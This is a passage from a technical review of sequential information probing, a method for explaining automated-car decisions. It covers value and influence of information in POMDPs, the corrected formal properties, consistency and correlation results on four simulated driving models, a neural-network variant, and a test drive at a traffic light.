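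V_F,s(b, K) = R(b_F,s, a) + γ Σ Pr(b′ | b_F,s, a) V_F,s′(b′, K − 1)

Here a is the action that the informed policy π_F chooses at belief b_F,s, and s′ is the next true state, which we must also average over. When K = 0, the formula ends with V(b′), the ordinary value for an agent without help.

In the crossroads, suppose that K = 2 and the near lane is clear. The agent updates its belief to be certain that the near lane is clear, then moves to the middle for a reward of 0. One revealed step remains, so the agent can see whether the far lane is clear or blocked. These are equally likely and give next values of 10 and 3, so the value of moving to the middle is 0 + (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5. With K = 1, the agent would reach the middle with no revealed steps left, and the same calculation gives −20, so it turns at the line instead.

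### What the agent knows about the revelation

Mahmud and colleagues propose three ways of returning the agent to the original model, which differ in what the agent can count on while it is in the mirror.

**Fixed-length probing (KS).** The agent stays in the mirror for exactly K steps and knows how many are left, so it can start a manoeuvre that is safe only if it can see throughout, as the car does when it moves to the middle.

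**Random-length probing (GE).** After each step, the agent stays in the mirror with probability λ, however long it has been there, so it gets 1 / (1 − λ) revealed steps on average. (The patent uses λ for the probability of leaving.) The agent knows λ and can tell whether it is still in the mirror, but it never knows whether the next step will be revealed.

The value of the probe under this rule is

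V_F,s(b, mirror) = R(b_F,s, a) + γ Σ Pr(b′ | b_F,s, a) [λ V_F,s′(b′, mirror) + (1 − λ) V(b′)]

**Unadapted probing (MY).** The features are visible for K steps, but the agent does not know that this will happen. It updates its belief each time and then follows its original policy, which assumes that it will get no more help.

The difference between a guarantee and an average matters a great deal at the crossroads. Mahmud and colleagues report that random-length probing does not make the car move forward twice, even when the expected length is more than six steps. The simplified version shows how this can happen. With λ = 0.85, the car sees the lanes for 6.7 steps on average. If it moves to the middle, it can still see with probability 0.85 and has to stop with probability 0.15, so the move is worth

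0.85 × 6.5 − 0.15 × 20 ≈ 2.5

Turning at the line is worth 4, so the car turns. The VoI is only 0.5, the same as for a single revealed step, although a guarantee of two steps gives 1.75. The car would move to the middle only if λ were above about 0.906, which means an average of 10.6 revealed steps. If the penalty for losing sight of the traffic halfway and having to stop in the middle were small, the car would take the risk at a much lower λ.

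Unadapted probing also gives a VoI of 0.5, however many steps it reveals, because under the original policy the car turns as soon as it knows the near lane is clear and so never reaches the middle. A long fixed-length probe gives a VoI of 3. Of that, 0.5 comes from reacting to what the car happens to learn, and the other 2.5 from planning around the fact that it will be able to see.

Unadapted probing doesn't require a new plan. An analyst can estimate its value by simulating the original policy many times with the features revealed. This makes it attractive for long probes. However, its results describe an agent that gets unexpected help, and a developer considering a better sensor usually wants to know how an agent would act if it could rely on that sensor.

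### Combining the two models

Computing the recursion separately for every possible belief would be impractical, so Mahmud and colleagues combine the original and the mirror into a single POMDP, which a standard planner can solve in advance.

For fixed-length probing, the combined model adds a countdown k to the state. Each action reduces k by 1 until it reaches 0, where it stays, and the rest of the state changes as before:

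T̄((s, k), a, (s′, k′)) = T(s, a, s′) if k′ = max(k − 1, 0), and 0 otherwise

While k′ is above 0, the agent observes the usual reading o, the countdown k′ and the true values F(s′). Once k′ reaches 0, it observes only the usual reading and that the countdown is over. A planner that solves this model finds the policy that makes the best use of the remaining steps. An exact solution for K = 6 also contains the answers for every shorter probe, because a two-step probe is the same problem as a six-step probe with two steps left.

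For random-length probing, a switch replaces the countdown. At each step while the switch is on, it stays on with probability λ and otherwise turns off permanently. The agent sees the revealed features only while the switch is on.

The switch only doubles the number of states, while a countdown multiplies it by K + 1. For K = 6, a model with 20 states grows to 140 with a countdown, but to only 40 with a random-length probe of any average length. Mahmud and colleagues therefore recommend random-length or unadapted probing when K is very large.

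In a POMDP, observations arrive after actions, but SIP reveals the features before the agent's first action. The analyst must therefore update the starting belief by hand, look up the updated belief's value in the solved model, and average the results over the possible true states. These lookups are fast enough to produce explanations while a car is driving, because the planner has already done the slow work of solving the model.

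When states are continuous, as positions and speeds are, the planner may be unable to list them or write down their transition probabilities. For such cases, Mahmud and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the action values for all groups of features. Their algorithm, Meta-CDQL, starts each training run from a situation that the original policy could have produced. It then picks a random group of features and simulates what happens when the agent can see them. VoI is the difference between two estimates, so an error in either one would look like an effect of information. To limit such errors, additional terms in the training objective keep the network's estimates close to the original agent's when nothing is revealed.

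### Properties of the value of information

Mahmud and colleagues list several formal properties of VoI. Most of them follow directly from the definition, but two need correcting.

VoI is zero if the group of features is empty or no steps are revealed, because the agent then learns nothing new. The paper also gives a VoI of zero for random-length probing with λ = 0. This doesn't fit its own formula, in which the agent starts in the mirror and sees the features once before it can leave. In the crossroads example, λ = 0 gives a VoI of 0.5, the same as for one revealed step. VoI would be zero only if the agent started in the original model.

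The features' shares add up to the total for all features. In any order of arrival, each feature is credited with the total after it arrives minus the total before. When these differences are added, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the total for all features minus the total for none. The total for none is zero, so the credits in every order add up to the total for all features, and so do their averages over the orders, which are the shares. In the crossroads with K = 2, the shares 1.125 and 0.625 add up to 1.75.

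**Unadapted probing never gives a higher value than fixed-length probing.** Both agents receive the same information for the same K steps. The fixed-length agent could follow the original policy, so its best policy is worth at least as much.

The patent adds random-length probing to this comparison and places it between the other two. This ordering does not always hold, even if the expected length is also K. Suppose a coin is tossed afresh at each step, and an agent earns 1 for guessing the toss correctly but can guess only on its second step. Unadapted probing for two steps always reveals the coin in time and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Random-length probing with an average of two steps has λ = 0.5, so it reveals the coin in time only half the time and raises the expected reward to 0.75. If the agent can guess only on its third step, fixed-length probing for two steps ends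 too early and has a VoI of 0. Random-length probing is still running at that step with probability 0.25, so its VoI is 0.125.

VoI is never negative for an agent that acts as well as possible and is free to ignore what it learns. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) describes how VoI can be negative when a decision-maker has to follow regulations that reflect economic priorities different from their own. For example, a bridge owner might avoid an inspection if finding even slight damage would oblige them to make a repair they consider unnecessary. A car that has to obey hard-coded rules could be in a similar position. VoI can also be negative under unadapted probing if the original policy is imperfect, because new information may lead the agent to beliefs for which it has learned to act badly.

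The paper's upper limit on VoI is the fully informed value Q_MDP minus the agent's actual value. As in the tiger problem, this limit is too low for information that arrives before the first action. Under Q_MDP, the car's best first action is to wait, for a total of −1 + 6.5 = 5.5. Subtracting the agent's actual value of 3 gives a limit of 2.5, but the actual VoI for three steps is 3.

Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compares the relevant quantities. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a for an agent that can see the state at every step, then

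V*(b) ≤ maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a) ≤ Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q(s, a)

V*(b) is the value of the best policy without help. The middle expression is Q_MDP, where the agent must choose one action for all the states it considers possible. In the right-hand expression, the agent sees the state first and picks the best action for it. These two expressions are equal only if some action is best in every state the agent considers possible. SIP reveals the features before the first action, so the right-hand expression is the correct one. For the crossroads it is 6, which gives an upper limit of 6 − 3 = 3, and probing both lanes for three steps reaches that limit.

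The choice of limit matters because Mahmud and colleagues suggest dividing VoI by its upper limit to get a score between 0 and 1, which would make different models easier to compare. With the printed limit, the crossroads would score 3 / 2.5 = 1.2 and the tiger problem about 1.26, while both score 1 with the corrected limit.

### How the two measures are related

If the group of features is empty, the two policies are identical, so IoI is zero. The features' shares must add up to the IoI of revealing all of them. The paper prints this sum rule with the empty set in place of the full set, which, read literally, would make the shares add up to zero for every behaviour. The patent prints the full set, and the cancelling argument for VoI confirms that this is correct.

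The last property in the paper connects IoI with VoI. It applies to a softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q(b,a). Taking the logarithm gives

ln π(a | b) = Q(b, a) − L(b), where L(b) = ln Σ e^Q(b,a′)

and the sum runs over all actions a′. The informed policy has the same form, with Q_F and L_F in place of Q and L. Subtracting one from the other gives the IoI of a single action for one possible true state:

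ln π(a | b) − ln π_F(a | b_F) = [L_F(b_F) − L(b)] − [Q_F(b_F, a) − Q(b, a)]

Mahmud and colleagues call the second bracket, averaged over the possible states, QoI. It measures how much the information would be worth to an agent that still had to take the observed action now and could use what it learned only afterwards. The first bracket resembles VoI but has L in place of V.

Whether they are the same depends on what V means. In entropy-regularised learning, agents earn a bonus for keeping their choices random, and the best policy is a softmax. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the value of a state, including this bonus, is then exactly L. If V is this value, the IoI of an action is exactly VoI − QoI.

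If V is instead the ordinary value of the best action, the two are only approximately equal. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) gives the standard inequality, which for this policy is

maxₐ Q(b, a) ≤ L(b) ≤ maxₐ Q(b, a) + ln |A|

where |A| is the number of actions. L therefore exceeds V by between 0 and ln |A|, and L_F exceeds V_F by an amount in the same range. The difference between these two errors is at most ln |A| in size, so for one action

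|IoI − (VoI − QoI)| ≤ ln |A|

We can check this on the tiger problem, where the VoI before the first listen is 4.84. An agent that knows where the tiger is but still has to listen once can expect −1 + 10 = 9, so QoI is 9 − 5.16 = 3.84. VoI exceeds QoI by 1, or about 1.44 bits after dividing by ln 2. The IoI of the listen is about 1.8 bits, so the gap is 0.4 bits, well within the limit of 2 bits for four actions.

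The relation also explains why, under a softmax policy, leaving as a precaution scored higher than listening in the tiger problem. If the agent took its best action, VoI − QoI is the reward an informed agent would lose by taking the same action.

The IoI of a whole behaviour is a sum over its actions, so the errors add up too. Mahmud and colleagues give log |A| as the limit for the entire sum, but the derivation supports that limit only for each action. A behaviour with N actions needs a limit of N · log |A|.

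A repeated coin toss shows that the larger limit is necessary. At each step the agent guesses a fresh coin, earning 5 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Without seeing the coin, it guesses heads or tails with probability 0.5 each. If it can see the coin, it guesses correctly with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or about 0.993. An observer sees the guesses but not the coins, so from what the observer knows, each guess has an even chance of being correct, and its average IoI is about 2.62 bits. VoI − QoI is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 per guess, or about 3.61 bits. The gap is 0.99 bits for one guess, just under the limit of 1 bit for two actions. For two guesses it is 1.98 bits, which exceeds the printed limit.

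The corrected limit is of little use for long behaviours. For a car that chooses among three actions, it allows a gap of 1.6 bits after one step and 32 bits after twenty. An analyst should therefore calculate the IoI of a long drive directly from the two policies.

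## Four simulated driving situations: how well the measures hold up

Mahmud and colleagues tested SIP on four simulated driving situations, including the crossroads. They measured how long the calculations take, whether repeated runs give the same explanation, whether VoI and IoI rank features alike, and whether the three variants agree. They also tested a neural-network version meant for models too large to solve directly.

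### The models and the planner

| Model | Situation | States | States with a six-step countdown | States with a random-length switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | Turning left across oncoming traffic that no signal holds back | 12 | 84 | 24 |
| Crossroads | The crossroads described above | 12 | 84 | 24 |
| Traffic light | Meeting an oncoming vehicle at a junction with a light | 24 | 168 | 48 |
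| Pedestrian | Meeting a pedestrian near a junction | 36 | 252 | 72 |

All four models heavily penalize collisions and near-collisions and reward the car for getting across quickly. The paper does not report the number of features in each model, but it must be small. If every combination of feature values is a state, a 12-state model has at most three features, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, and the other two models have at most four.

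The planner was SARSOP, a widely used program that finds approximate solutions to POMDPs. It represents the value function as a collection of planes. Each plane gives the expected reward of one plan for every possible belief, and the value of a belief is the height of the highest plane at that point:

V(b) = max α · b

Here α lists a plan's expected reward in each state, and the maximum is over all plans found so far. SARSOP saves time by concentrating on beliefs the agent could reach by acting well. Because the solution is approximate, two runs can produce different plans and therefore different explanations.

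For the timing test, Mahmud and colleagues compared fixed-length probing for six steps with random-length probing at λ = 0.85, which has a similar average length. Averaged over 30 runs, fixed-length probing took longer. When they increased K from 2 to 10, the time grew faster than in proportion to K. The chart of these times has a scale from 0.1 to 100 seconds, although the pedestrian model grows less than fourfold over the same range of K, from 108 states to 396.

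These models are smaller than those a real vehicle might use. *Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing*, the Nissan patent, gives 300 states as an example of a limit for one driving scenario. Adding a six-step countdown would increase that to 2,100 states, while adding a random-length switch would increase it to 600. The planner would also have to solve seven such models if there were three features, and 15 if there were four.

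Unadapted probing avoids this advance work, but it has to run its simulations whenever someone asks for a VoI, so it is slower than the other two variants while the car is driving.

### Do repeated runs agree?

To measure consistency, Mahmud and colleagues repeated the advance calculation 30 times and used each result to explain the same scenarios. If E is one explanation and Ē is the average explanation for that scenario over all the runs, the score is

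Consistency = −log [average of (E − Ē)²]

where the average is over all runs and scenarios. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 4 means that explanations typically differ from their average by about 0.14, and a score of 8 means about 0.02.

| Variant | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length, VoI | 4.0 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Fixed-length, IoI | 14.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
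| Random-length, VoI | 35.5 | 35.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Random-length, IoI | 35.5 | 35.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Unadapted, VoI | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Unadapted, IoI | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Scores of about 35 mean that the runs gave practically identical answers. The infinite scores are less impressive than they look, because unadapted probing calculates IoI from the agent's existing policy without solving anything new, so all 30 runs repeat the same calculation. The same variant's low VoI scores come from sampling error. Simulating ten times as many drives would cut the average squared error to a tenth and raise the score by about 2.3.

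In the eight comparisons for fixed-length and random-length probing, IoI is less consistent than VoI in three, more consistent in three and equally consistent in two. These results do not support the pattern Mahmud and colleagues see, in which IoI is no more consistent than VoI. They attribute the pattern to IoI depending on a whole sequence of beliefs, while VoI depends only on the first.

The comparison is doubtful in any case, because VoI is measured in units of reward and IoI in bits. Multiplying every reward by 10 would lower the VoI score by about 4.6 without changing the best policy. So a higher VoI score for the pedestrian model than for the left turn shows that its explanations are more reliable only if the rewards in the two models are on the same scale.

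Mahmud and colleagues call the consistency of the SARSOP results "highly reliable", but consistent results can still be wrong. For example, a method that always gave every feature a score of 1 would have infinite consistency without explaining anything.

### Does the value of information predict its influence?

VoI can be calculated before the car acts, but calculating IoI requires a finished behaviour. Mahmud and colleagues therefore asked whether the features with the highest VoI at the start also had the most influence on what the car did. They ranked the features by VoI and by the absolute value of IoI, then compared the two rankings.

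They compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Without ties, a correlation of 0.42 means that the rankings agree on 71% of pairs.

| Variant | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
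| Fixed-length | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Random-length | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Unadapted | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The correlation is positive in every case. It varies much more between models than between variants. Mahmud and colleagues suggest this is because the sensors and traffic are more random in some models than in others, but they did not test this by changing the randomness within a model.

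Some of the agreement between the two measures follows from their definitions. A feature that would never change any of the car's decisions has zero VoI and zero IoI, so it ranks last on both. A model with one irrelevant feature and two relevant ones would therefore have a positive average correlation even if the measures ranked the relevant features at random.

Taking the absolute value of IoI also limits what the test can show. If agents look for information with a high VoI and stop looking once they have it, as Mahmud and colleagues argue, a high VoI should go with a positive IoI. But in this test, a large negative IoI counts as equally good support. For example, the score of −8.3 bits for moving forward twice at the crossroads would count as evidence of strong influence, which is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the car was looking for information.

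The correlations therefore support a weaker claim, that VoI helps predict which features will affect the car's behaviour. They do not show whether those features affect it because the car tries to find out about them.

### When the variants disagree

The same rank correlation shows how far the choice of variant affects the explanation.

| Variants compared | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
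|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length and random-length, VoI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fixed-length and random-length, IoI | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Fixed-length and unadapted, VoI | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Fixed-length and unadapted, IoI | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Random-length and unadapted, VoI | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Random-length and unadapted, IoI | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

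Mahmud and colleagues conclude that random-length and unadapted probing resemble each other more than they resemble fixed-length probing, because neither guarantees the agent information for several steps. This is true of IoI in all four models, but of VoI only in the left turn and pedestrian models. At the crossroads, the VoI ranking from random-length probing is closer to the fixed-length ranking (0.80) than to the unadapted one (0.64), and for the traffic light the two figures are almost equal.

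The variants usually agree more about IoI than about VoI. One likely reason is that IoI covers only actions the car took, whereas VoI also includes gains from manoeuvres the car never attempts without help. A guarantee of information matters most for those manoeuvres.

The probing variants agree least on VoI in the pedestrian model. Fixed-length and unadapted probing have a correlation of 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs of features in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Fixed-length and random-length probing have a correlation of 0.31 and order about 66% of pairs the same way. A developer who wanted to know which feature mattered most in this model could easily get a different answer from each variant.

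The simplified crossroads shows how this can happen even when the calculation is correct. The far lane has by far the larger share of VoI in a long fixed-length probe, but its share is 0 with unadapted probing or with random-length probing at λ = 0.85. This is because the far lane matters only if the car can count on seeing it from the middle of the junction.

A developer should therefore choose the variant that matches the question:

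- Fixed-length probing suits a decision about whether to install a better sensor.
- Random-length probing suits information that may stop at any moment, such as messages from other vehicles over an unreliable radio link. The value of λ should match how long the link usually lasts.
- Unadapted probing suits a test of the present software.

If the variants disagree, it helps to simulate the car under each one and find the first action that differs. At the crossroads, this is the move into the middle. Knowing that action is more useful to a developer than an average of the three rankings.

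Random error may also explain some of the disagreement. In the pedestrian model, unadapted probing has a VoI consistency of only 2.0, so features with similar values could swap ranks between runs. Random error is less likely to explain the low agreement between fixed-length and random-length probing, whose consistency scores are 8.2 and 4.6. The paper does not report how far apart the features' values are or how many scenarios it averaged over, so the size of the effect is unclear.

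### A neural network for larger models

Meta-CDQL, the version of SIP for continuous states, is a form of deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns action values from simulated experience. It trains two networks together. The belief network turns the history of actions and observations into a list of numbers that serves as the belief, and the value network uses that list to estimate the value of each action. The same pair of networks handles every group of features, so there is no need to train a separate pair for each.

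The algorithm stores what happens at each step of the simulated probes and adjusts the networks to reduce the average of

[r + γ Qᴹ(h′, a*) − Qᴹ(h, a)]²

Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history one step later, and a* is the action with the highest estimated value at that point. Qᴹ is the new value estimate. The error is zero when the estimated value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

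To get VoI, one subtracts the original networks' estimate from the new networks' estimate. If the new networks overestimate every value by 2, for instance, every group of features appears to be worth 2 more than it is, even the empty group. The training objective therefore includes three penalties, called regularisers, which apply only when no features are revealed:

- L_QD penalises differences between the new and original action values.
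- L_RD penalises differences between the outputs of the new and original belief networks.
- L_RD2 feeds both of these outputs into the original value network and penalises differences between the resulting action values.

According to the patent, the last penalty is meant for unadapted probing, where the original policy must act on beliefs from the new network. L_RD alone would not be enough, because two lists of numbers can be close together and still produce different values in the original network.

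Mahmud and colleagues tested Meta-CDQL on the same four models. Its explanations were less consistent than SARSOP's except for the VoI from unadapted probing at the crossroads, which scored 1.1 with both methods, and the infinite scores for unadapted IoI. Its scores for fixed-length and random-length probing were all between 1.1 and 2.7. In the traffic-light model, its VoI score for fixed-length probing was 1.3, compared with 8.2 for SARSOP, so the typical deviation was about 30 times larger.

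They also measured how well the new networks predict the original policy's actions, with and without L_QD:

| Variant | Left turn | Crossroads | Traffic light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length, with L_QD | 97.2 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Fixed-length, without L_QD | 95.2 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Random-length, with L_QD | 98.7 | 98.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Random-length, without L_QD | 96.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 92.1 |

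The L_QD penalty raised agreement by 2.0 to 5.8 points and sped up training. The test removed only this penalty, so it does not show whether the other two help.

If the figures are percentages, even the regularised networks chose a different action up to 8.7% of the time. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a 20-step drive would have about an 84% chance of containing at least one. This matters for IoI because a change of action counts as an effect of information. A developer can check for false effects by calculating the score with no features revealed, which should give zero.

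Mahmud and colleagues suggest training several networks and combining them to improve consistency. Averaging would reduce errors that vary from one network to another, but not errors that all the networks share. The experiment could have tested for shared errors by comparing the networks' values with SARSOP's, since SARSOP had already solved the same four models. The paper reports how much the networks' explanations vary, but not how far they are from SARSOP's. It also includes no test on a continuous model, which is what Meta-CDQL was designed for.

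*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) takes a related approach to learning the value of information. It hides random parts of an agent's history and trains a network to predict, from what remains, the action values estimated from the full history. It then evaluates the action chosen with less information using an estimate based on more. If the better-informed choice is evaluated with the same estimate, it can never score lower, so a mismatch between two networks cannot produce a negative value of information. The method uses these values to credit earlier actions for the information they gathered. It does not test SIP.

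### Comparisons still to be made

None of the experiments checks whether SIP correctly identifies information-seeking actions, because the actions in the four models aren't labeled as information-seeking or not. The models are small enough that a researcher could create these labels by replacing the observations with blank readings, solving each model again, and noting which actions the car no longer takes. If IoI identifies information-seeking, these actions should score higher than the ones the car still takes. The tiger problem suggests that IoI would sometimes fail this test, since listening for the tiger and leaving out of caution both scored 4.75 bits.

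On the four models, Mahmud and colleagues also compare the three variants only with one another, and not with competing methods such as Wang, Pynadath and Hill's, which explains a POMDP policy by telling people how likely various events are. They criticise earlier methods for changing what an agent knows for a single step. The crossroads proves that a longer probe can rank the features differently from a one-step probe, but they do not report how often this happens.

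Whether SIP helps people understand an agent is also an open question, and the SIP paper leaves user studies to future work. In support of VoI, Mahmud and colleagues cite large user studies in which people preferred explanations based on an agent's value function, but the agents in those studies could see the full state. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports two further user studies of a different method, whose explanations participants strongly preferred to those of other leading systems.

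No one appears to have published a replication of the four-model experiments or a later study comparing SIP with another method. Baier and colleagues do not discuss SIP in their 2026 overview, though they name partial observability as one thing that makes an agent's plan hard to communicate.

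## A test vehicle waiting at a traffic light

Mahmud and colleagues also ran SIP on a real automated car during a test drive in a city, with a safety driver on board. The car stopped at a red light. When the light turned green, the car stayed still for a moment because its estimate of the light's state was still uncertain. On the developers' screen, a question mark lit up over the traffic light.

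The screen has a question mark for every feature in the car's decision models, and each mark becomes more opaque as the feature's value of information (VoI) rises. While the light was red, the car's estimate of it was accurate and no mark was visible. Just after the light changed, the mark over it was bright. Fainter marks appeared over oncoming traffic, which would matter once the car had passed the light.

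The car plans with separate small POMDPs rather than one large one. They cover different interactions, such as those with a pedestrian, another vehicle or a traffic signal, and together they decide whether to go, stop, edge forward or turn. The system produces ten explanations a second for each of about 20 POMDPs, or roughly 200 a second. The Nissan patent, *Vehicle decision making using sequential information probing*, gives ten decisions a second as an example rate for the control system, so the explanations can keep up with the decisions.

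### How the question mark follows the car's belief

The SIP paper does not give the VoI figures behind the marks, but a small model with invented numbers shows how they might rise and fall. Going gives a reward of 10 if the light is green and −100 if it is red. Waiting a tenth of a second gives −1 if the light is green, because the car could have been moving, and 0 if it is red. Each wait gives the car a new reading, which is correct 80% of the time. The errors are independent, the light does not change again, and later rewards count in full.

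Each green reading multiplies the odds of green by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each red reading divides them by 4. The best policy is to wait until the probability of green reaches about 0.985.

| Car's probability that the light is green | Best action | VoI of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | Wait | 0.2 |
| 0.06 | Wait | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | Wait | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | Wait | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | Wait | 3.9 |
| 0.94 | Wait | 3.0 |
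| 0.985 | Go | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | Go | 0.1 |

For example, if the light has a 0.5 probability of being green, an informed car would go on green and wait on red, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Without help, the car needs three more green readings than red ones before it goes. If the light is green, this takes five readings on average. If it is red, there is a 1 in 64 chance that false readings will eventually make the car drive through it. The expected reward without help is therefore 0.5 × (10 − 5) − 0.5 × 100 / 64, or about 1.7, and the VoI is 5 − 1.7 = 3.3.

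If the car assigns a probability of 0.015 to green when the light changes, it takes ten readings on average, or about a second, before it goes. During that second the mark over the light brightens and then starts to fade. The mark is brightest at a probability of 0.8, when the light is probably green but going is still too risky.

The patent describes the same scene and adds that the method does not probe a signal whose state the car already knows. This shortcut is exact for a single-step probe, since revealing what the car is already certain of changes nothing. But a longer probe would also reveal when the light changes. If there were a 10% chance of the light changing during the probe, and seeing the change would save the car ten readings, the VoI would be about 1 even though the car was certain that the light was red.

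### A car in an unknown lane

The main example in the patent is a right turn at a junction, where another car is approaching from the left and has the right of way. The other car would cross the automated car's path only if it is in one of two lanes. If the automated car can't tell which lane the other car is in, it may wait until it can, or wait until the other car has gone past. In both cases, an onlooker sees a car standing at a junction.

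Suppose the other car is equally likely to be in either lane, its lane becomes visible after one step, and it passes after four steps. The reward is −1 for each step of waiting, 10 for a safe turn and −100 for a collision.

| What the car can learn | Best plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the lane | Wait four steps, then turn | 6 |
| The lane, after one step | Wait one step, then turn if the way is clear | 7.5 |
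| The lane, before its first action | Turn at once if the way is clear, otherwise wait | 8 |

The VoI of the lane is 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, so the question mark would be faint. The information the car gains by watching is worth more, 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, but the car would wait even if it could learn nothing. Its first wait therefore serves mainly to pursue its goal and partly to gather information. A developer who saw only the faint mark would miss that the car is also gathering information.

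The 0.5 is also an average of two very different changes. Learning that the other car is in the harmless lane raises the expected reward from 7.5 to 10, and learning that it is in the other lane lowers the expected reward to 6. The information is still useful in the second case, because it shows that the car has to wait.

The owners filed the patent in January 2024 and received it in February 2026. All three of its independent claims include both measuring the impact of each feature and updating the vehicle's decision-making process. On a plain reading, they would not cover a system that only displayed question marks. A further claim covers using the resulting agent to control the vehicle. The patent reports no test of whether such updates improve driving.

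### Confident mistakes

Because SIP averages over the car's own belief, a faint mark shows only that the car is confident, as in the tiger problem. Suppose the car's signal is red, but its camera mistakes the next lane's green arrow for that signal. Every reading is wrong in the same way, but the car treats the readings as independent evidence. Five of them raise its probability of green from 0.5 to 0.999. The VoI is then only 0.1, so the mark is almost invisible as the car drives through the red light, even though knowing the true colour would prevent a loss of 100.

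The opposite mistake makes the car wait at a green light. If low sun makes the light look red, the car's estimated probability of green may stay near 0.015, with a VoI of 0.2. Passengers would see the same kind of delay as in the test drive, but with hardly any mark to explain it.

Mahmud and colleagues suggest that developers look for features that should have mattered but were not highlighted. A developer who sees that the light is green but not highlighted might infer that the car is misreading it. But this works only if the developer already knows what the car has got wrong.

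After the drive, developers could label the recording with the true colour of the light and repeat the calculation, using what each car would really get in the true state. For the misread red light, an informed car would wait and get 0, while the misled car would get −100, so the information would be worth 0 − (−100) = 100. If developers only put the true state into the VoI formula, they would subtract the misled car's expected payoff, 110 × 0.999 − 100, or about 9.9, from the informed car's 0. The resulting VoI of −9.9 would wrongly imply that the information was harmful.

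Confident mistakes also weaken the case for updating the car as the patent proposes. If the car directed its attention by VoI, it would give very low priority to a light that it had misread with great confidence.

### Many models, one action

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Online Decision-Making for Scalable Autonomous Systems* (2017), shows how a car can combine many small POMDPs, one for each vehicle or pedestrian it meets. Each POMDP keeps its own belief and outputs an action, and the car takes the most cautious of these actions. In the paper's example, the POMDPs for one vehicle and a pedestrian output "stop" and the POMDP for a second vehicle outputs "go", so the car stops. The planner solves each type of problem once and reuses the solution for every new vehicle or pedestrian, so a crowded junction requires no new planning.

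The SIP paper explains each POMDP separately and does not say whether the test car uses this rule. Suppose the light has just turned green and a pedestrian is still on the crossing. The traffic-light model's belief about the colour is uncertain, and its VoI is 3.9. The pedestrian model's belief about the pedestrian is certain, and its VoI is 0. The screen would show a bright mark over the light and nothing over the pedestrian, yet the car would stay where it was even if the light were known to be green.

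Uncertainty in two models can also combine to keep the car waiting. If one model is uncertain about the light and the other about a pedestrian near the kerb, resolving either uncertainty alone may not change the car's action, while resolving both would let the car proceed. Shapley values can divide such a joint effect, but only among features within the same model.

The patent lists several other ways to combine the proposals, such as taking the one with the highest confidence score. Under that rule, if the traffic-light model proposed stopping with a confidence of 0.6 and another model proposed going with a confidence of 0.95, the car would drive off with a bright question mark over the light.

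To avoid these errors, developers could reveal a feature in every model that contains it, combine the new proposals and check whether the car's action changes. They could also display what the 2017 paper calls regret, which is how much reward a model expects to lose because the car did not follow its proposal:

regret = Q(b, proposed action) − Q(b, action taken)

If the traffic-light model predicts with certainty that the light is green while the car waits for a pedestrian, that model has positive regret and the pedestrian model has none. Developers could use this difference to identify which model kept the car waiting.

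### Causes outside the models

A question mark can appear only over something that one of the POMDPs includes. If a police officer is directing traffic at the junction and none of the POMDPs has a feature for hand signals, no mark appears over the officer, however much the car would gain by understanding the signals. If the officer's arm also hides the light from the camera, the mark appears over the light.

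The models can also be wrong about the car's sensors. In the traffic-light example, the model sets the accuracy of the car's readings at 80%. If their true accuracy is 99%, the car takes about six readings to go from a probability of 0.015 to 0.985, but with the correct figure it would need only about two. The mark over the light is bright during the unnecessary delay, so a developer might decide to buy a better camera when the fault is the accuracy figure in the model.

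### What a bright mark explains

The faint marks over oncoming traffic show another limit of the display. They appeared because information about those vehicles would help the car later, even though the vehicles were not keeping it at the light. The display does not show the influence of information (IoI), which would be needed to explain the wait.

IoI would distinguish the light from the oncoming traffic. Suppose that the car can only go or wait, that it assigns probability 0.8 to the light being green, and that the best action has probability 0.9 after smoothing. If the light is green, an informed car would wait with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. For the light, the IoI of the wait is therefore 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. For the traffic, it is 0 if knowing more about the traffic would not make the car go any sooner. As in the tiger problem, a high IoI would not prove that the car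 was waiting in order to learn something.

The evidence from the deployment is thin. Mahmud and colleagues illustrate one scene, chosen for its simplicity, and report no user study. They write that the display helps developers explore possible reasons for the car's behaviour and find faults, but they describe no fault that a developer found with it. A stronger test would take many recorded pauses, reveal the true colour of the light in each, and count how often the car would have moved off. Developers could then check whether bright marks had distinguished those pauses from the others.

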